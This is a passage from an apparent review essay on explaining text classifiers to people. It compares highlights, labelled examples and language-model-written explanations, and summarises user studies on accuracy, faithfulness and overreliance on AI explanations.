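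Kenny and colleagues see this as an improvement in people's understanding, since a picture of a pie with lemons on it does contain a lemon. But the boxes made wrong labels seem more correct, and the study did not measure whether people could classify the images better. A clearer link to a misleading example could make it harder for a reader to catch a classifier's mistakes.

### Choosing examples for one shared property

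Another approach is to choose examples that share the relevant property but differ in other ways. Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* with a model that scores how similar two sentences are. They explained each score with analogies, which are other pairs of sentences related in a similar way.

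In one case, two sentences described damaging logging and fishing by foreign companies, but only one mentioned a "dolphin scheme". The analogy was a pair of sentences about trade between Singapore and the United States, only one of which added that Singapore is a small city-state. The pairs are about different subjects, but in each, one sentence gives a little more context than the other. This similarity is easier to notice because everything else is different.

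The method looks for sentence pairs that score nearly the same as the original pair, have a similar relation between their sentences, and differ from one another as much as possible. The researchers asked 41 people, most of them with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics, to predict whether the model would call two sentences similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. People did about equally well with analogies and with the best feature-based explanation, with no significant difference between the two. They did significantly better with either one than with ordinary examples, which the researchers made by finding typical sentences for each half of the pair separately.

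This study tested simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output, and the explanations came close to revealing the answer. Participants saw the model's scores for the analogies, and the method had chosen analogies whose scores matched the one they were trying to predict. The feature-based explanation included its own estimate of the score along with the important words. Analogies chosen only for having a similar relation were less useful, especially for long sentences, as one would expect if people relied partly on the matching scores.

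In their comments, some participants said they trusted the analogies more than a list of words, while others found it easier to reason about the words that differed. A couple wanted both so they could check one against the other.

For hotel reviews, the same idea would mean showing several deceptive reviews that all name the city and mention a husband but differ in the hotel, the mood and the story. A reader might then notice what the reviews have in common, which is difficult with a single neighbour that resembles the original review in many irrelevant ways. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues did not test this kind of task.

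### Which reasons have support on text?

The evidence is most direct for the extra time that examples take, because Lai and Tan measured it while people classified whole texts. But they did not vary the length of the examples, so the link between reading time and accuracy remains a conjecture.

Qu and colleagues' results support the idea that people need help finding the relevant part of an example. Their study used real reviews and ordinary readers, but it tested judgments about words rather than whole texts. The problem is probably at least as bad when readers don't know which word to look for.

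It is still a conjecture that mismatched ideas of similarity make people less accurate at classifying text. Liu and colleagues' results are strong, but they depend on images for which people's judgments of similarity are a good guide to the label. The effects of conflicting and misleading neighbours are also uncertain for text, because the clearest results come from images and the biography experiment did not show the same harm.

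An experiment on the hotel reviews could separate these explanations by showing three groups the same two neighbours in different forms. One group would see the full reviews, another only a few relevant sentences, and a third the full reviews with the shared words marked. If the short version helped and the marked version did not, reading time would be the likelier obstacle. A fourth group could see neighbours that people had judged to be similar, which would test the mismatch.

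Such an experiment would need many more than 80 people per group, because the disadvantage these reasons are meant to explain may be very small.

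## Does a written explanation from a language model work better than either?

People prefer written explanations to highlights, but there is little evidence that written explanations make people more accurate. One experiment compared written explanations, highlights, and the AI's label alone. Accuracy differed by less than two percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. Written explanations did make people follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong.

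Participants in Lai and colleagues' experiments complained that they couldn't tell from the highlights why a word mattered. A language model can give a reason in a sentence, such as that people who only imagine a stay name the city because they have no details to describe. But that reason may be unrelated to how the classifier reached its prediction.

### What people think of written explanations

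*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations with highlights for identifying fake product reviews. It measured only participants' opinions, not their accuracy.

Naveed and colleagues began by asking ten people to think aloud while judging reviews. The participants considered cues such as personal detail, consistency, emotional tone and the writer's likely motive. The researchers put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT 5.0, which classified each review and explained its answer. The highlights came from a different classifier and a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a neural network's output back through its layers to score each word.

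One review called a product a Christmas gift for a daughter and later a birthday gift for a son. ChatGPT's explanation included the conflict and a comparison of the review to two reviews stitched together. Highlights can mark *daughter* and *son* but can't show that the two statements seem to conflict. A reader can check this reason against the text and may disagree with it, since a parent could have bought the product twice.

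In the main study, 166 people saw both explanations side by side for six reviews and rated which was better. The scale ran from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

The rating for help with the decision is also an opinion, because participants said which explanation helped them decide better and the researchers did not check their decisions. ChatGPT had classified all the reviews correctly, so the study did not test written explanations of wrong labels. The ratings for satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated, and most of the others were closely related too, so the table probably reflects one general preference more than six separate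 advantages.

Such a preference is weak evidence about accuracy because people's ratings poorly predicted their performance in the studies by Hase and Bansal and by Lai and colleagues.

*Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) also evaluates the quality of explanations, in this case from a detector of AI-written text that shows readers the signs behind its verdict. The paper reports an average win rate of 72.3% on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility, but this doesn't measure how well readers can tell who wrote a text.

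Naveed and colleagues argue that highlights suit tasks like judging sentiment, where particular words clearly belong to one label, and they don't claim that written explanations are always better. They think highlights suit fake reviews less well because genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary. The hotel reviews only partly fit this argument, because a classifier that just counted words labelled 87% of them correctly. The words were informative even though readers couldn't see why, so a written reason might be useful there too.

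### Does the reason match the prediction?

*Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (Cahlik et al., 2025) distinguishes plausible explanations, which are logically sound, from faithful ones, which describe how the model really reached its decision.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a classifier that counts words labels the invented review of the spotless bathroom deceptive because of *my* and *Chicago*. A language model asked to justify this label might write that the praise is vague and could apply to any hotel. Many readers would find that convincing, but the classifier can't tell whether praise is vague.

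Even when the same language model makes a prediction and explains it, the explanation can give a reason that played no part in the prediction. Naveed and colleagues asked ChatGPT for reasons that match how people think, without trying to reproduce the classifier's logic, then told it to turn these into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for shoppers. They did not measure faithfulness, and they acknowledge the danger of persuasive but misleading explanations.

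An unfaithful reason can still help if it points to something in the text that readers can check, such as the daughter and the son. It is less useful for deciding whether to trust the prediction. If a language model can write an equally good reason for either label, the quality of the reason is very weak evidence of which label is right.

Some systems give the language model less freedom. *EvalxNLP* (2025) uses one only to describe word-importance scores in sentences, because a language model's own account of a decision may be unfaithful. *NotAI.AI* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, bases its written explanations on how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Two automatic judges rated 94.5% to 98.6% of these explanations as faithful to the detector's evidence.

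This makes the explanation more faithful but brings back the original complaint. Stating that "my" counted strongly towards "deceptive" adds little to a dark red highlight on the word. To explain why the word matters, the language model has to go beyond the scores, and the scores don't guarantee that what it adds is true.

### Written reasons, highlights and the label alone

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared written reasons and highlights with showing the prediction alone. Participants read short messages in which a tutor praised a student for solving a maths problem, and judged whether the praise was effective. Effective praise is specific and recognises effort, so "good job" isn't enough. Two experienced tutors had labelled the messages, and a researcher settled their disagreements.

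The 95 participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each participant made 20 judgments under each of five conditions. GPT-4 supplied a label, a written reason and highlights on the parts of the message that it classified as good praise. The researchers chose the messages so that GPT-4's label was right on 16 of every 20.

This table combines the two groups of participants.

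| Help | Accuracy | Gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when GPT-4 was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 52.6% | 23.7% |
| Label | 72.3% | 70.8% | 17.0% |
| Label and highlights | 73.5% | 72.4% | 15.0% |
| Label and written reason | 73.7% | 77.4% | 13.5% |
| Label, highlights and written reason | 74.9% | 77.9% | 12.1% |

Neither kind of explanation had a significant effect on accuracy. Written reasons and highlights differed by 0.2 points, and the spread of participants' scores suggests that the true difference is probably no more than about three points in either direction. Both could still improve accuracy by a point or two over the label alone.

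Written reasons made people significantly more likely to accept GPT-4's wrong labels and significantly less likely to reject its correct ones (p = 0.004 for both), while highlights had no significant effect on either. Compared with seeing the label alone, people who also saw a written reason gained about 2.7 points of accuracy on messages that GPT-4 got right and lost 1.3 on the others. As with the heatmap in the hotel-review experiment, the net gain came from following a fairly accurate AI more often.

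People in every condition were less accurate than GPT-4, which scored 80%. The explanations also slowed people down. The average judgment took six or seven seconds with the label alone and between 10 and 13 seconds with any explanation.

Trained tutors rejected GPT-4's correct labels more often than the people from Prolific did, even though the tutors were no more accurate without help (69.6% against 71.4%). They therefore had little to gain from overruling GPT-4.

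GPT-4 chose the highlights itself, whereas LIME and similar methods calculate them from a classifier's behaviour. The highlights may therefore be as unfaithful as the written reasons. They also marked only good praise, which made them rather like signed highlights for a single label. The result may not carry over to highlights that show a classifier's word weights.

### Reading an explanation instead of the evidence

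An older experiment shows that wrong explanations can be convincing. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those of 2026. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool others.

One group saw only the claims. Another saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT wrote from the same paragraphs, including its verdict. People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation took about 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for the paragraphs.

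With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points between the paragraphs and the explanation. But the two had very different effects when ChatGPT was wrong.

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |
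| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Many participants said that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT, or that its explanation looked convincing because it quoted the paragraphs. Those who caught a mistake often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim about a man's death in Massachusetts and burial in New York, then gave details that confirmed it.

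Si and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance by showing people one explanation of why a claim was true and another of why it was false. This raised accuracy when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong but lowered it when that explanation was right, because people had to choose between two arguments. ChatGPT could make up facts to support a false claim. For example, when arguing for a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it repeated that rank, although he ranked fifth.

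People shown both ChatGPT's explanation and the Wikipedia paragraphs were not significantly more accurate than people shown only one of them, and they took slightly longer than people shown only the paragraphs. When people shown both overruled a wrong explanation, they mostly relied on the paragraphs.

No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the explanation added. The verdict was right on 78% of claims, and people who saw it with the explanation were slightly less accurate than they would have been if they had copied it every time.

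A more accurate language model would make the explanations more useful on average. If the model were right 95% of the time and people responded to it in the same way, they would be about 84% accurate with its explanations and 78% accurate with the paragraphs. They would still do worse with the explanations than with the paragraphs on the few claims the model got wrong, and they would be more accurate overall if they just copied the model's answers.

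The Wikipedia paragraphs are evidence about the answer, like the passage about Thoreau in the trivia game. A labelled example would be a different claim marked true or false, so the benefit of the paragraphs doesn't show that similar labelled texts help people classify.

### The disinformation study

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) recruited 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge eight news articles about the environment, crime and gender. Each person rated an article's truthfulness, saw an AI system's rating, and then rated the article again.

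The AI system was simulated. The researchers fixed its ratings in advance and made two of the eight wrong, so it was right 75% of the time. Each participant saw one of three versions:

- the AI's rating alone
- the rating with highlights and a score for how difficult the article was to read, with yellow for passages relevant to its truthfulness and cyan for emotional language
- the rating with a short written explanation

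The researchers chose the highlights by hand and took the written explanations from the fact-checking website Snopes. The study therefore tests what a very good language model might write, not actual model output. The written explanations could also include facts from outside the article, which highlights can't. If the explanations worked better, those facts could be the reason.

| Group | Accuracy before seeing the AI's rating | Accuracy afterwards |
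|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The improvement was significant for the crowdworkers but not for the journalists. The crowdworkers also ended up more accurate than the AI alone, so they reached complementary performance. These figures combine all three versions, including the one without an explanation, so they don't show what the explanations contributed. Some of the improvement may also have come from judging each article a second time.

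Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers in the version with highlights (p = 0.02) but not in the version with written explanations (p = 0.32). However, the gap was also not significant in the version with the rating alone (p = 0.06), and at most ten journalists saw each version. The tests compare crowdworkers with journalists within each version, so they don't show that written explanations work better than highlights or the rating alone.

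The evidence on overconfidence comes from the two articles that the AI rated wrongly. Crowdworkers and journalists both became less accurate on these after seeing its rating, and crowdworkers followed the wrong ratings more. Schmitt and colleagues link this blind trust to the explanations, especially the written ones. Crowdworkers reported more trust in the AI with either kind of explanation than with the rating alone. But the tests for the wrongly rated articles compare types of article, not versions of the system, so the wrong rating alone could have misled people.

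A later paper, *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), reports the same experiment. It also reports recruiting 600 people and excluding 167, and several test results match the earlier paper's exactly. Its stated sample of 406 is the number of crowdworkers in the earlier paper. The two papers therefore count as one study, with 433 participants including the journalists.

The 2025 paper concludes more cautiously that explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve performance, and could lead to overconfidence. Median accuracy was highest with written explanations, but people's results also varied more. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, cites the 2024 version for the claim that written explanations can improve non-experts' accuracy but create blind trust. The published tests don't isolate either effect.

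### What this means for highlights and examples

None of these experiments compared highlights, similar labelled texts and written reasons on the same task. Chen, Li and colleagues came closest, testing highlights, written reasons and predictions alone. Their participants studied examples of good and bad praise during training, but did not see similar examples beside the message they were judging.

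Some experiments combine a written explanation with other kinds of help. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which people judge whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. In one condition they see only a predicted label, and in another they see a pattern such as "promotes violence", an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. The excerpt works much like a highlight, so a difference between these conditions could come from the excerpt, the explanation or both.

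The recent studies therefore provide little evidence on whether highlights work better than examples. None of them tested labelled examples, but they do provide another case in which adding highlights to a visible prediction did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

Written sentences might even be more useful with examples than with highlights. A sentence could state which similarities matter, for instance that both reviews name the city but describe nothing inside the hotel. Qu and colleagues' phrases did something similar, but for single words.

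A test comparing highlights, examples and written explanations would need to show one group the label with a sentence that contains no information about the text. Even random highlights raised accuracy in Lai and Tan's experiment, and a fluent but empty sentence might be at least as persuasive.
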